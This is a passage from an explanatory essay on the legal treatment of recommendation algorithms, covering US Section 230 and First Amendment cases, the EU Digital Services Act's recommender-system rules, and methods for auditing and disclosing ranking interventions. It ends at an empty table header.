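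Courts use "neutral" narrowly, to mean that a tool treats lawful and unlawful material alike. Its owner can use it for any purpose, including profit. Phillips-Brown instead defines neutrality by aim, so a feed that puts advertising revenue ahead of what its users want is not neutral, even if it treats all topics equally.

In *Force v. Facebook* (2019), the Second Circuit applied similar reasoning to recommendations. Victims of Hamas attacks in Israel and their families argued that Facebook had introduced Hamas's posts to people likely to sympathise with them. The majority replied that matching posts with readers is part of publishing, and that Facebook used the same factors whatever a post was about. Chief Judge Robert Katzmann disagreed in part. He thought that when Facebook suggests a friend or a group, it adds its own message that the user will be interested. Judges have repeated both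 positions in later cases.

### Pilaf and propaganda

In November 2015 Islamic State gunmen in Paris killed Nohemi Gonzalez, an American student. Her family sued Google, arguing that YouTube had helped the group by recommending its videos. The Ninth Circuit ruled for Google, and the Supreme Court heard the appeal in February 2023.

Justice Clarence Thomas asked the family's lawyer whether YouTube recommended Islamic State videos with a special algorithm or with the one it used for cooking videos. The lawyer said it was the same one. Thomas said that if the algorithm shows more Uzbek pilaf videos to a viewer who likes them, and more Islamic State videos to someone who watches those, he did not see how a neutral suggestion amounted to helping terrorists. Justice Sonia Sotomayor said she could imagine Section 230 not protecting a company that colluded with the Islamic State and designed an algorithm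 to find likely recruits and lead them to the group.

Only the company in Sotomayor's example wants the effect, so by the test of intention its algorithm is policy-directed and the one in Thomas's example is not. Most difficult cases fall between these two examples, such as the weight Facebook gave angry reactions after its own researchers had reported the effects. Justice Neil Gorsuch doubted that the neutral-tools test was any use. He pointed out that the test does not appear in the statute and that companies design most algorithms to maximise profit.

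In May 2023, the Supreme Court declined to interpret Section 230 in *Gonzalez v. Google* because the plaintiffs' claim seemed likely to fail for the same reason as the claim in *Twitter v. Taamneh*, which it decided the same day. In *Taamneh*, relatives of a man killed in an Islamic State attack on an Istanbul nightclub accused Twitter, Google and Facebook of aiding and abetting the attack. The justices unanimously rejected the claim. Justice Thomas wrote for the Court that the companies' algorithms matched any kind of content with the users most likely to view it, so their help to the Islamic State was passive.

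*Taamneh* therefore helps a company that can show its algorithm treated all content alike, but only against claims that require knowing assistance. Negligence requires only carelessness, and a company can be careless about the effects of such an algorithm.

### When a ranking is the platform's own speech

In 2021 Florida and Texas passed laws that limited how large platforms could remove or demote users' posts. Supporters said the companies were suppressing conservatives. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court sent the challenges to both laws back to the lower courts because those courts had not considered the full range of services the laws might cover. The Court did not finally decide whether either law was constitutional.

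In her majority opinion, Justice Elena Kagan explained how the First Amendment applies to a feed like Facebook's. In a passage that the Ninth Circuit quotes, Kagan wrote that when platforms use their own standards to decide what to display and in what order, "they are making expressive choices". A newspaper does the same when it chooses which letters to print, and it makes no difference that a platform carries out its choices with software.

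The majority expressly left open the case of a feed that responds only to what users do online and applies no content standards. Justice Amy Coney Barrett, who joined the majority, reasoned in a concurrence that if people at a company decide to demote a kind of post and an algorithm carries out the decision, the result expresses their judgement. An algorithm that shows each user whatever that user will probably like, however, may express nobody's judgement. Barrett had similar doubts about a company that tells an AI system to remove "hateful" posts and lets it work out what is hateful.

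This is close to Tene and Polonetsky's distinction, and policy-directed feeds get more protection. Florida and Texas complained that the platforms were imposing their own views, but the majority treated having views as the reason a platform was entitled to protection.

Most feeds combine both kinds of ranking. Facebook's demotion of stories that fact-checkers had rated false is plainly editorial. The weights in its engagement formula are harder to classify. Facebook originally counted an angry reaction as five likes and finally gave it a weight of zero. The zero looks more like an editorial judgement than the five, although both are numbers in the same formula.

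A court's decision can therefore depend on how a particular feed works. In September 2025 the Ninth Circuit declined to block most of a California law that restricts personalised feeds for minors, partly because it could not tell whether such feeds were expressive without examining each one.

### *Anderson v. TikTok*

Ten-year-old Nylah Anderson died in 2021 after attempting the "Blackout Challenge", in which people choke themselves on camera. TikTok had recommended a video of the challenge on her "For You Page". Her mother sued, and a district judge dismissed the case under Section 230. In August 2024 the Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, reversed the dismissal (Insurance Journal, 2024).

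The court read *Moody* as holding that a platform engages in its own protected speech when it curates other people's posts with an expressive algorithm. According to TeachPrivacy, the court concluded that "doing so amounts to first-party speech under § 230, too". Section 230 protects platforms only from liability for information that someone else provides, so the court reasoned that it did not cover TikTok's own recommendation.

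The Federalist Society's *Let the Algorithm Speak?* asks in its title whether First Amendment and Section 230 protections are now "inversely related". If a company challenges a state law by telling one court that its feed is its own speech, an injured person can cite that statement in another court to contest the company's Section 230 immunity.

*Moody* is weak support for treating a platform's curation as its own speech under Section 230. Truth on the Market's *Between a TikTok and a Hard Place* (2024) points out that the phrase "first-party speech" never appears in the *Moody* majority opinion, which discusses how platforms compile third parties' speech. The editor of an anthology expresses a view by choosing the poems but does not write them. Publishers also choose and arrange other people's work, and Congress passed Section 230 to protect services that did so. If every such choice made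 the material the platform's own speech, little of that protection would remain.

The Third Circuit's use of *Moody* has a further problem. The feeds in *Moody* were expressive because the platforms had standards for the content itself. TikTok's algorithm relied on factors such as a user's demographics and past behaviour, which do little to show whether TikTok had any standard for the videos.

EPIC's *In Anderson v. TikTok, the Third Circuit Applies Questionable First Amendment Reasoning* defends the result on other grounds. EPIC argues that the family was suing over TikTok's own conduct in designing a system that repeatedly pushed dangerous videos to its most vulnerable users. This is a better argument, because the court would not have to decide whether an algorithm has a message. But if the same system had repeatedly pushed cooking videos, Nylah would not have been harmed, so the claim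 still depends on the content of other people's videos. Many judges regard that as enough for Section 230 to apply.

### The decisions of 2025 and 2026

Most appeals courts have not followed *Anderson*. In February 2025 the Fourth Circuit held that Section 230 barred a claim that Facebook's algorithm had helped radicalise the man who murdered nine people at a church in Charleston, South Carolina. In July a divided New York appeals court ruled the same way in *Patterson v. Meta*, a group of lawsuits over the 2022 shooting in which a white gunman killed ten Black people at a Buffalo supermarket.

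Cahill's *N.Y. Appellate Court Holds That Section 230 and First Amendment Protect* (2025) explains that the New York majority treated recommendations as both publishing, which Section 230 protects, and editorial decisions, which the First Amendment protects. This offers platforms a way out of the dilemma that *Anderson* created, because Section 230 applies if a recommendation counts as handling somebody else's speech, and the First Amendment applies if it counts as the platform's own. But the First Amendment does not protect speakers from every kind of liability, and *Moody* left open whether it covers a feed that only follows users' behaviour. A platform with such a feed could lose both protections if a court accepted EPIC's argument.

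*Doe 1 v. Meta*, which the Ninth Circuit decided in April 2026, shows how broadly the neutral-tools idea can apply. Two Rohingya women, members of a mostly Muslim minority in Myanmar, alleged that Facebook's 2009 algorithm helped incite the attacks that drove them from their villages. The court illustrated their theory with a hypothetical user who posts a recipe for fish curry and then a false story about a Rohingya conspiracy. The story gets more comments and angry reactions, so Facebook shows it to more people, and the user learns to post more conspiracy stories and fewer recipes.

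The Ninth Circuit held that Section 230 barred the claim. It called the system of likes and comments neutral on its face because the women had not plausibly alleged that the algorithm treated anti-Rohingya posts differently from other posts. The women also relied on *Moody* to argue that the algorithm was Meta's own message. That argument was hard to sustain because they had alleged that Facebook promoted whatever kept people on the site, not posts whose content it preferred.

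A formula that treats every topic alike can still favour hateful posts if they get more reactions. The court did not deny this, but it asked only whether Meta had contributed to what made the posts unlawful. Meta's choice to reward engagement did not matter to that question.

All three judges nevertheless wrote or joined opinions complaining that their court's earlier decisions had extended Section 230 too far. Judge Marsha Berzon, joined by Judge William Fletcher, would have followed *Anderson*. She thinks every recommendation carries a message from the company, whether it is personalised, based on general popularity or picked by hand. Judge Ryan Nelson wanted to wait for a case about a more modern algorithm than Facebook's from 2009. He suggested that a good test would be a platform that promotes or hides posts because of "value-laden editorial choices" rather than users' likely engagement.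 Nelson's approach would expose a policy-directed feed to more liability than one that only follows its users, while Berzon's would treat the two almost alike.

In *Ninth Circuit Panel Goes Out of Its Way to Question Section 230*, Goldman (2026) thought the facts presented a straightforward case for protection. Curley (2026) reports in *Meta Says 9th Circ. Needn't Revisit Facebook Genocide Ruling* that the women asked the full court to rehear the case and that Meta opposed the request in June.

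New York's highest court then upheld the dismissal of *Patterson* by four votes to three on 23 November 2026. Goldman (2026), in *NY's Highest Court Says Social Media Services Aren't Liable for Buffalo Shooting*, notes that the majority relied on Section 230 only for Discord, Amazon, Twitch and 4chan, because the complaints had not identified any addictive features of those services. The claims against Meta, Alphabet and Reddit failed for lack of causation, because the gunman's crime was "so extraordinary as to sever the causal chain" between those companies' designs and the deaths.

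The platforms won, but their main argument had less support than in the court below. The majority limited its ruling to cases in which a design allegedly harmed the attacker and not the people suing. Judge Caitlin Halligan, who cast the fourth vote, agreed with the three dissenters that the families had properly alleged wrongful design of addictive products. She also wrote that the court's older test, which protects "traditional editorial functions", gives little help in deciding whether modern platforms perform those functions.

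### Addiction cases

Thousands of other lawsuits avoid much of the dispute about recommendations by challenging features that may cause harm whatever a feed contains. The Ninth Circuit's *People of the State of California v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2026) lists the allegations, among them that Facebook and Instagram encourage addictive behaviour and fail to verify users' ages. The model for such claims is *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021), which concerned a Snapchat filter that displayed a user's speed. The Ninth Circuit allowed that case to proceed because the filter allegedly encouraged reckless driving independently of other people's posts.

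A feature is hard to separate from the content it delivers. In 2026 a Los Angeles jury found Meta and Google liable for harming a young woman's mental health. Meta asked the judge to discard the verdict under Section 230, arguing that she was addicted to third-party content, not to the platforms themselves, according to Law360's *Meta Says Section 230 Foils Social Media Addiction Verdict*. In the federal cases, the trial judge allowed many claims to go forward but held that Section 230 bars some claims about how Meta publishes other people's posts.

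On 10 August 2026 the Ninth Circuit dismissed Meta's pretrial appeal, holding that Section 230 is a defence to liability and gives no right to avoid being sued. The court also refused to delay a trial of several states' claims that was due to start that month, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Celebrates Yet Another Court Order Denying Meta's Attempt* (2026). Four days later, MediaPost's *Meta To SCOTUS* (2026) reported that Meta had asked the Supreme Court to review a Nevada ruling that let a similar case proceed.

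In most of the country, but not in the Third Circuit, Section 230 still protects platforms that recommend harmful posts, though several of the judges who apply this rule no longer think it is correct. The Supreme Court has not decided whether Section 230 covers recommendations, or whether a feed based only on users' behaviour is speech, so a company cannot assume that the same description of its algorithm will help it in every case.

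### Neutral and passive hosts in the EU

European law makes neutrality a condition of protection from liability, though in a limited sense. Under the e-Commerce Directive of 2000, a host was not liable for unlawful material that users stored with it if it did not know about the material and removed it promptly on finding out. In *Google France* (2010), the Court of Justice held that this exemption applies only to a service whose role is neutral, meaning technical, automatic and passive, so that it neither knows about nor controls what it stores.

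A year later, in *L'Oréal v eBay*, the court said that a marketplace takes an active role if it helps sellers promote their offers or improve how they present them. That seemed to put the exemption at risk for any service that makes recommendations. But in a 2021 judgment about YouTube and the file-hosting service Uploaded, the court held that YouTube does not lose the exemption merely because it automatically indexes videos and recommends them according to users' preferences. It loses the exemption only if it knows about, or controls, the particular unlawful material. A platform whose algorithm ranks millions of videos can therefore still be passive in law, though it may take an active role if an employee helps a seller word an advertisement.

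The Digital Services Act, which has applied in full since February 2024, keeps this exemption and the distinction between neutral and active hosts. It adds that a host does not lose protection just because it looks for illegal content in good faith. This avoids the result of the 1995 Prodigy case, in which moderating posts exposed the platform to liability. The largest platforms must also assess and reduce the risks that their recommender systems create for society, whether or not they are neutral hosts. The EU therefore has separate rules for liability for an unlawful post and responsibility for the design of the whole feed, while American courts still try to resolve both under one sentence of Section 230, a 1996 law.

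The exemption does not excuse a platform from other laws. In December 2025 the Court of Justice held that the operator of a Romanian classified-ads site could not use the exemption to avoid its duties under data protection law. Someone had posted a false advertisement on the site that presented a woman as offering sexual services.

### What designers should record

Keeping no written record of editorial purposes is a mistake, even though *Anderson* may seem to make it the safest choice, because a company that later wants First Amendment protection will need evidence that people chose a standard and that the software applied it. The lack of a record does not make a feed neutral either, and opponents can still examine the code, the experiments and the messages between engineers. After the Ninth Circuit's August ruling, a company that loses an early argument about Section 230 will usually have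 to go through that examination, and perhaps a trial, before it can appeal.

A company does better to describe each part of its feed separately. For an engagement formula, it might record the behaviour the formula predicts, the weights, who approved them and what the alternatives were. For a demotion rule, it would record the kind of post, the reason for moving it down and the evidence that the rule works. The company can then truthfully tell a court that the formula follows users' behaviour and the rule expresses its own standards. If it calls the whole feed neutral in an injury case and its editorial voice in a challenge to a state law, its opponents in each case will quote what it said in the other.

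Designers should also record effects they did not intend. The purpose of a ranking may decide whether it is speech, but a negligence claim is more likely to depend on what the company knew and how it responded. Suppose a test shows that a new weight doubles the number of violent videos that 13-year-olds see. If the team launches the change anyway, a note that it wanted only to increase viewing time will not help the company much. A dated record of a decision to lower the weight for that age group, with the results of a second test, would be useful evidence of care, even in a court that regards the decision as the company's own speech.

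## Disclosing an intervention, and detecting one that was not disclosed

A company's dated notes may help it in court, but its users never see them. Tene and Polonetsky want users to know when a company has edited their results, and say the editing must be "visible, reviewable, and expressly declared".

### Labelled advertising as a model

Tene and Polonetsky compare an edited ranking with a *native advertisement*, a paid item that looks like the articles around it. In 2015 the Federal Trade Commission declared such advertisements deceptive if their format misleads people about their commercial nature. The reader of an enthusiastic car review needs to know that the carmaker paid for it, but does not need to see the publisher's accounts. Similarly, Tene and Polonetsky ask for a notice that results have been edited and on what principles, without requiring disclosure of the source code.

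To decide what needs disclosing, they borrow law professor Jack Balkin's idea of an *information fiduciary*, a company that people rely on as they rely on a doctor or a lawyer. Someone who buys a fitness tracker assumes that it is meant to benefit the wearer. If the maker also uses it to enrol wearers in a social experiment, the maker has to tell them. On this view, a company discloses the aims its users would not expect, which is a much smaller task than listing every choice its engineers made.

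Native advertising also shows that a company can publish a disclosure and leave nearly everyone uninformed. In an experiment published in 2016, Bartosz Wojdynski and Nathaniel Evans gave 242 people a news page containing a labelled advertisement, and only 17 recognised it as advertising. More people recognised it when the label said "advertising" or "sponsored", and when the label was in the middle or at the bottom of the page instead of the top.

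Tene and Polonetsky also want interventions reviewed before they reach users. They build on law professor Ryan Calo's proposal for small committees inside companies, modelled on the boards that approve medical research. Members with different expertise would apply principles set in advance. They would write policies for designing and reviewing algorithms, judge whether people should intervene in a result, and answer to people inside and outside the company for their decisions.

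A company can easily abolish such a board. Google announced an outside advisory council on AI in March 2019 and dissolved it nine days later, after employees objected to one of its members. But even with a weak board, the team that wants a change has to explain it in writing to people who did not design it, and the company can reuse much of that explanation in the public disclosure.

### The longer way home

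The simplest case for disclosure is the navigation app that sends a driver home by a longer route to reduce congestion, because the driver is worse off while other people benefit. Tene and Polonetsky also describe an app that promises tourists the safest streets but sends them through high-crime areas to correct for social inequality. They expect a company that hides such an aim to lose its users' trust.

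Google Maps introduced a milder version in the United States in October 2021. Google had said that the app would by default choose the route with the lowest estimated emissions if it took about as long as the fastest one. A leaf marks the greener route. When that route is noticeably slower, the app shows both routes, with the difference in time and the estimated fuel saving, and the driver chooses. Drivers can also turn off the preference in the settings.

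When two routes take equally long, defaulting to the one that uses less fuel supplements the aim of getting the driver home quickly. It slightly overrides that aim if the default takes a minute longer, which the phrase "about as long" allows. One extra minute each way on 220 working days adds up to more than seven hours a year. Many drivers would accept that to save fuel, but they can decide only if the app shows them the extra time.

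Google estimated that these routes had prevented 1.2 million tonnes of emissions by the end of 2022 and 2.9 million by the end of 2023, equal to the yearly emissions of about 650,000 cars. Both estimates come from the company's own models of fuel use and depend on an assumption about which routes drivers would otherwise have taken.

Unlike the driver in Google's case, who saves money on fuel, the driver in the congestion example gains nothing directly, so the company may fear that disclosure would stop the intervention from working. A laboratory experiment published by Hendrik Bruns and colleagues in 2018 gives some reason to doubt this. Participants contributed more to reducing carbon emissions when the researchers had preselected an amount, and telling them about the default's influence, its purpose, or both did not significantly weaken the effect. But a commuter who faces the same choice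 every evening might be less willing to accept the default.

### What Article 27 requires

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) turned part of this demand into law for *recommender systems*, the software that suggests or ranks content. Under Article 27, whose text appears in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*, an online platform must set out the "main parameters" of its recommender system in plain language in its terms and conditions. It must name the most significant criteria and give the reasons for their relative importance. If it offers several ways of ordering content, it must let users switch between them at any time, directly from the part of the screen where the ranking appears. The largest platforms and search engines must also offer at least one option that does not use *profiling*, the automated analysis of a person's data and behaviour.

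The duty concerns how the system works in general. *The EU Digital Services Act* (2025) contrasts it with Article 26, which requires platforms to explain individual advertisements. A user can therefore learn that viewing history counts, but not why a particular video came first. The law firm Freshfields lists time spent, location and user ratings as other typical parameters. A platform must explain their relative importance but need not publish the numerical weights, so Facebook could have met the requirement without revealing that an angry reaction once counted as five likes.

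Article 27 does not cover search engines, although the largest must offer an option without profiling. Peers (2026), in *Digital Services Act*, reports that the European Commission added ChatGPT to its list of very large search engines in August 2026, so the narrower duty now applies to a chatbot.

Article 27 applies whether or not a parameter serves a social policy. A platform has to disclose that it relies on viewing time and that it demotes posts fact-checkers have rated false, if both are significant. The law therefore requires more disclosure than Tene and Polonetsky call for in this respect, but less when an intervention is small or rare. For example, a rule that raises one politician's posts may greatly affect an election without being a main parameter of the system.

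Article 27 of the Digital Services Act is meant to help people understand how a platform prioritises information and influence the result, according to the explanatory text in Prighter's *Recital 70*. A fair test of the article is whether people can do both. Budzinski and Karg (2022), in *Algorithmic Search and Recommender Systems in the Digital Services Act*, predicted that the transparency rules would remain "a paper tiger" because they prevent neither distorted competition nor ideological bias, but Article 27 does not try to prohibit bias.

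### Meta's disappearing choice

Regulators and courts have so far paid more attention to how users switch between feeds than to how platforms explain the way feeds work. In September 2025, shortly before a parliamentary election, the Dutch digital rights group Bits of Freedom sued Meta. Facebook and Instagram offered feeds without profiling, but the profiled feed came back whenever a user reopened the app or moved to another section.

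On 2 October the Amsterdam District Court held that this broke Article 27. *Ineffective by design* (Fabbri, 2026) quotes the court's finding that having to choose again and again "leads to choice fatigue". The court gave Meta two weeks to start preserving each user's choice and to make the option easy to reach. Meta replied that this would take six to twelve months. It made the changes on 6 January 2026, though about 4% of users were not due to get them until mid-March.

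The penalty for delay was €100,000 a day up to €5 million, which Meta would have reached after 50 days. In March the Amsterdam Court of Appeal doubled the maximum because the original was too weak an incentive for a company with Meta's finances (*Meta Ireland vs Bits of Freedom*, 2026). The court rejected Bits of Freedom's complaint that users would miss the small arrow that opens the menu of feeds, because it found the symbol familiar enough. The group had also objected that the feed without profiling lacked useful functions, but the court did not rule on this because the group had attached no claim to it. A platform might therefore respect a user's choice of feed and still make that feed unattractive.

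Meta dropped its challenge to the main finding in that appeal but said it would contest the finding in full proceedings. It later took the case to the Dutch Supreme Court. Meta changed the apps only for users in the Netherlands, according to EDRi's *Ireland investigates Meta for breaching the DSA*. People elsewhere depend largely on regulators in Ireland, where Meta has its EU base. On 5 May 2026 the Irish media regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, opened inquiries into whether the two apps obstruct the choice or manipulate users away from it (*Two investigations commenced into Meta, in respect of Facebook & Instagram*, 2026). By July Meta was asking a court to halt the inquiries, according to The Irish Times' *Facebook parent Meta launches legal challenge to Coimisiún na Meán investigations* (2026).

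Fabbri noted at the end of July that the Commission had not yet explained in detail what a compliant switch looks like. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which represents Europe's privacy regulators, gave some guidance in September when it adopted *Guidelines 3/2025 on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR* (2026). Under the guidelines, platforms should present the options equally and not nudge users towards profiling. They should also stop collecting data to profile a user while the non-profiled feed is on. Peers notes that, despite the Dutch result, EU case law has not settled whether private groups can enforce the DSA in court.

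### Checking the explanation

The duty to explain has produced fewer cases. In June 2025 the shopping site AliExpress made binding commitments to the Commission, including plain-language information on how it recommends products. In *Lessons From AliExpress’ Binding Commitments Under EU's Digital Services Act*, Chapman (2025) objected that general information is not enough and that the company should disclose its input data and weights. Fortune (2026) reported that AliExpress was fined in July 2026 for doing too little about illegal products, not for its explanations. The Commission is also examining whether the fashion retailer Shein discloses its main parameters, according to the European Commission's *Commission launches investigation into Shein under the Digital Services Act* (2026). The Commission's preliminary finding against TikTok in November 2026 concerned harm from the feed's "rabbit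 hole effect", not disclosure.

Large platforms must also pay for independent audits, but these have not always established whether the controls work. *Beyond the Checkbox* (2026) compares two. YouTube's auditor, EY, inspected recommendations before and after changing the settings and concluded that users' choices made a difference. TikTok's auditor, KPMG, could not get enough evidence to determine whether the settings had changed recommendations properly throughout the period. *Agentic AI* (2026) summarises early outside audits that found significant gaps between the criteria platforms documented and the recommendations researchers observed.

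### Do people notice editing?

People often do not notice that a feed is filtered until someone shows them. In a 2015 study, Motahhare Eslami and colleagues interviewed 40 Facebook users, 25 of whom did not know that software selected the posts in their News Feed. Several had blamed their friends when posts did not appear. The researchers then showed participants everything their friends had posted beside what Facebook had displayed. Those who had not known about the selection were at first surprised and angry. Two to six months later, most were about as satisfied with Facebook as before, and they used the site more actively and felt more in control.

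Facebook ran a larger experiment for a week in January 2012, showing some of 689,003 users fewer positive or fewer negative posts to test whether moods spread. Widespread public outcry followed only after the researchers published their results in 2014. During India's 2014 election, Robert Epstein and Ronald Robertson showed 2,150 undecided voters search results that favoured one candidate, and 99.5% gave no sign of noticing.

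Users' silence is therefore not evidence that a ranking is unedited. The test of expectation is also weaker, because many people have no definite expectation that an edited ranking could violate.

### Do people accept fairness adjustments?

Whether people accept an adjustment depends on what it does. Allison Koenecke and colleagues (2023) studied online advertisements for food assistance in California. Advertising to Spanish speakers cost more per enrolment, so a campaign that maximised total enrolments reached few Spanish speakers. The researchers described the trade-off to 1,532 Americans, and most preferred to enrol fewer people in total if more Spanish speakers could join.

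People answer differently when asked about hiring. In a 2019 Pew Research Center survey of about 6,600 American adults, 74% wanted employers to consider only qualifications, even if this made the workforce less diverse, while 24% wanted them to consider race and ethnicity as well. Pew asked about employers in general, not about software. The two results are compatible, because an extra advertisement takes a job from no identifiable person, whereas a preference in hiring may. A company can't infer from public support for one fairness intervention that people will accept another.

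People also judge a system by how it treats them. Ruotong Wang and colleagues (2020) asked 579 people to imagine that an algorithm had approved or rejected them for a privilege on a work platform. Their ratings of the algorithm's fairness rose more when it approved them than they fell when it was described as very biased against some groups. A firm that surveys only the applicants it hired will therefore overestimate how fair applicants think its system is.

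### Does disclosure raise trust?

Tene and Polonetsky expect openness to protect trust, and the experiments support them only in part. René Kizilcec (2016) studied 103 students whose grades came from other students' marks, adjusted by an algorithm. Students who got a lower grade than they expected trusted the process less, unless they got a short explanation of the adjustment. Their trust was lower again when the explanation also included the raw marks and the details of the calculation. Students who got the grade they expected trusted the process about equally, however much they were told.

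Disclosure can also lower trust. In 13 experiments that Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann published in 2025, people trusted someone less if that person admitted using AI for their work, and less still if somebody else exposed it. These experiments concerned people's use of a tool and not changes to a ranking, but a company that edits results faces a similar choice. Disclosing an edit may lower trust in the company now, but concealing it will probably lower trust more if an auditor or a former employee reveals it later. So the case for disclosure cannot rest on popularity. A notice that makes some drivers abandon the navigation app has still served its purpose, because those drivers did not want the service they were getting.

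### Test accounts and paired queries

If a company discloses nothing, outsiders can create accounts and record what the platform shows each one. *Auditing Political Exposure Bias* describes 120 such accounts, run on X for six weeks around the 2024 American election. Some followed left-wing accounts, some right-wing ones, some both and some neither. X disproportionately recommended a few very popular users to every group, and the feed it showed new accounts with no political history leaned right.

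An artificial account does not behave like a person, because it has no friends and clicks only as its programmer decides. Researchers can instead compare the feeds of real users, as Smitha Milli's team did on Twitter. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023), an earlier version of that study, lists 26 outcomes that the team had registered in advance. The team also corrected its statistics for testing so many outcomes at once. Without such precautions, an auditor who checks dozens of outcomes is likely to find an apparent bias by chance.

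In a paired query, an auditor submits two inputs that differ in only one detail. An auditor of a hiring tool, for example, could submit 300 pairs of applications that differ only in the first name. If the two applications in a pair get different scores, the name caused the difference, provided that the tool always gives identical applications the same score. This is stronger evidence than Latanya Sweeney had about advertisements, because advertisers' bids and other people's clicks could vary from one search to the next.

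The method detects differences in treatment only for the attributes the auditor thinks to vary. A tool that ignores names but marks down gaps in employment would pass a test that varied only names, although such gaps are more common among mothers. Finding a difference also does not show that anyone introduced it deliberately. Reuters reported in 2018 that an experimental recruiting tool at Amazon, since abandoned, had learned from past applications to penalise the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain". Paired applications would have exposed the penalty, but the developers had not written it into the tool.

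### The jump in Musk's engagement

A sudden break in a platform's figures may reveal a change that test accounts missed. On 13 July 2024 a gunman tried to kill Donald Trump, and soon afterwards Elon Musk, who owns X, endorsed Trump. Timothy Graham and Mark Andrejevic later compared engagement with Musk's posts and other prominent accounts' posts. According to the abstract in Pixel Envy's *Potential Algorithmic Bias on X During the 2024 U.S. Election*, they found a structural break in mid-July. Musk's posts then got about 138% more views and 238% more reposts than before. Republican-leaning accounts also gained more views than Democratic-leaning ones, though not significantly more reposts or likes.

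All the accounts in the study rose to some extent, so the researchers had to compare growth rates. Suppose that one account's average views go from 10 million to 24 million while those of similar accounts go from 2 million to 3 million. The first has grown by a factor of 2.4 and the others by 1.5, which leaves an unexplained factor of

2.4 / 1.5 = 1.6

The division removes anything that affected every account equally, such as more people opening X that week, but not anything specific to one account, such as the attention Musk had just drawn by endorsing a candidate who had survived a shooting. heise online's *X/Twitter apparently moved to the right on an identifiable date* places the break on the day of the shooting.

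An engagement-based ranking could have produced the jump without any change to its code. If more people react to a post, the software shows it to more people, some of whom react in turn. The reported figures fit this fairly well. Reposts rose to 3.38 times their earlier level and views to 2.38 times, so each view led to about 40% more reposts than before, as we would expect if people had become more interested in Musk. A boost to his posts would have raised views without necessarily making viewers more likely to share them. Greater interest and a boost could also have occurred together. Tech Policy Press' *New Research Points to Possible Algorithmic Bias on X* rightly called the findings preliminary.

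There is better evidence for an earlier episode. In February 2023 the newsletter Platformer reported that Musk, annoyed that President Biden's Super Bowl tweet had got more views than his own, had engineers change the system to promote his tweets. *Cross-platform impact of social media algorithmic adjustments on public discourse* (2024) found that from 13 to 16 February, views of Musk's tweets rose to about four standard deviations above their level at the start of the month, while views of Biden's showed no such rise. The chance that a viewer would interact with a tweet did not increase, as would be expected from a change in display. But the evidence of intent came from people inside the company, and even they described a wish for attention, not a political programme.

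Other breaks are harder to interpret. *Did the Musk Takeover Boost Contentious Actors on Twitter?* (2022) found that contentious accounts gained engagement after Musk bought the company, but concluded that only experiments could separate the effect of the purchase from any bias already in the algorithm. *Analyzing News Engagement on Facebook* (2024) found that engagement with news fell until the end of 2017, rose until early 2020 and then dropped abruptly. The researchers could compare these shifts with two algorithm changes that Facebook had documented, but monthly figures cannot separate the effect of an algorithm change in early 2020 from that of the start of the pandemic.

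A time series can therefore give investigators a date. To establish intent, they need the code changes made around that date, the messages requesting them and the names of the people who approved them. A regulator can demand this evidence, but an academic usually cannot.

### Published code

Twitter published much of its recommendation code in March 2023. Readers quickly found labels that marked a tweet's author as a Democrat, a Republican or Elon Musk. The company said it used the labels only to measure how changes affected each group, and it removed them. Outsiders could see that the labels existed but not what staff had done with the measurements. Staff could have used the labels to keep the system even-handed or to favour Musk.

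Twitter also published weights for its ranking formula, including 0.5 for a like and 13.5 for a reply, so a predicted reply counted as much as 27 predicted likes. Specific weights help a critic far more than a general statement that engagement matters. But the formula applies them to predictions from a trained model, and nobody can reproduce those predictions from the formula alone. In January 2026, X released the code of a newer version in which a trained model had replaced most of the hand-written rules, so readers could learn less about the policy from the code.

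Companies often justify secrecy by saying that people would game a published ranking. *Strategic Games and Algorithmic Transparency* (2019) objects that policy debates often simply assume this. The risk depends on what the company discloses. If a hiring tool rewards the word "teamwork", applicants who find out will add it. But if a firm reserves ten interviews for people who have never had a job, an applicant with a ten-year career can't easily claim one.

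Publishing code also doesn't prove that it is the code the company runs. Tene and Polonetsky mention a possible solution from cryptography. A company can deposit a sealed digital fingerprint of its decision rule before using it, and later prove that it applied that rule, or that the rule has a certain property, without revealing the rule itself. An auditor could then detect whether the company had secretly replaced the rule, but could not tell from the proof whether the rule was a good one.

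### Does disclosing only directed systems mislead?

Tene and Polonetsky place stricter duties of disclosure on policy-directed algorithms than on policy-neutral ones. But Cathy O'Neil claims that no algorithm is morally neutral because, as she wrote in Cato Unbound, "We embed ethics into our objective functions." If she is right, a notice on only some systems falsely implies that the others contain no values. The hospital software that predicted costs would have carried no notice, since nobody had meant to disadvantage black patients.

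The objection implies a prediction about how people interpret a missing label, and Gordon Pennycook and colleagues (2020) tested something similar with false news. They showed 5,271 people a set of headlines. When some of the false headlines carried a warning, people found the false ones without a warning more believable than they did when there were no warnings. A second experiment, with 1,568 people, added a "verified" mark to some true headlines. A missing label then no longer suggested that someone had checked the headline, and the effect disappeared.

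This inference can be reasonable. Suppose that 30 of 100 services override their stated aim for some other value, and that half of those 30 disclose it. Among the 85 services without a notice, 15 override their aim, or 18%. Someone who knew only the overall rate of 30% would be right to trust a service more after learning that it has no notice. But people who assume that every service that overrides its aim discloses it will trust all 85, including the 15 that override their aim without disclosing it.

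The objection therefore succeeds against a rule that presumes an algorithm is neutral when its company discloses nothing, but it does not show that every company should issue the same warning. If every app announced that its design reflected human values, the driver on the longer route would learn nothing from the announcement. Pew's 2018 survey of 4,594 American adults found that 58% already thought computer programs would always reflect some human bias. Users need to know which values affect the result they received, and whether those values work against what they asked for.

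In *Recommendation Power*, Franck and Peitz (2026) start from the recommendation an independent adviser would give and distinguish fifteen other objectives that may lead a platform away from it, some commercial, some strategic and some concerned with welfare. The benchmark also involves judgements, since two honest advisers may disagree. But a company can still say that it moved its own products or its slower routes up the ranking, without claiming that the rest of the ranking is free of values.

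A better rule would require every company to state its system's aim, its target variable and the disparities it knows about, much as US agencies now ask chatbot vendors for summaries of their models. A company that lets another value override the aim would also have to say so, separately and prominently. Under this rule, the maker of the hospital software would have had to state that the software predicted costs, as Obermeyer later recommended, without admitting to any bad intention.

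### A record for the call-centre firm

Suppose that the call-centre firm has retrained its model on the assessors' grades, because supervisors were underrating women, and has also decided to keep some interviews for people who have never had a job. It tries the new version on last year's 1,000 applicants, half of them women, and fills in this record:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
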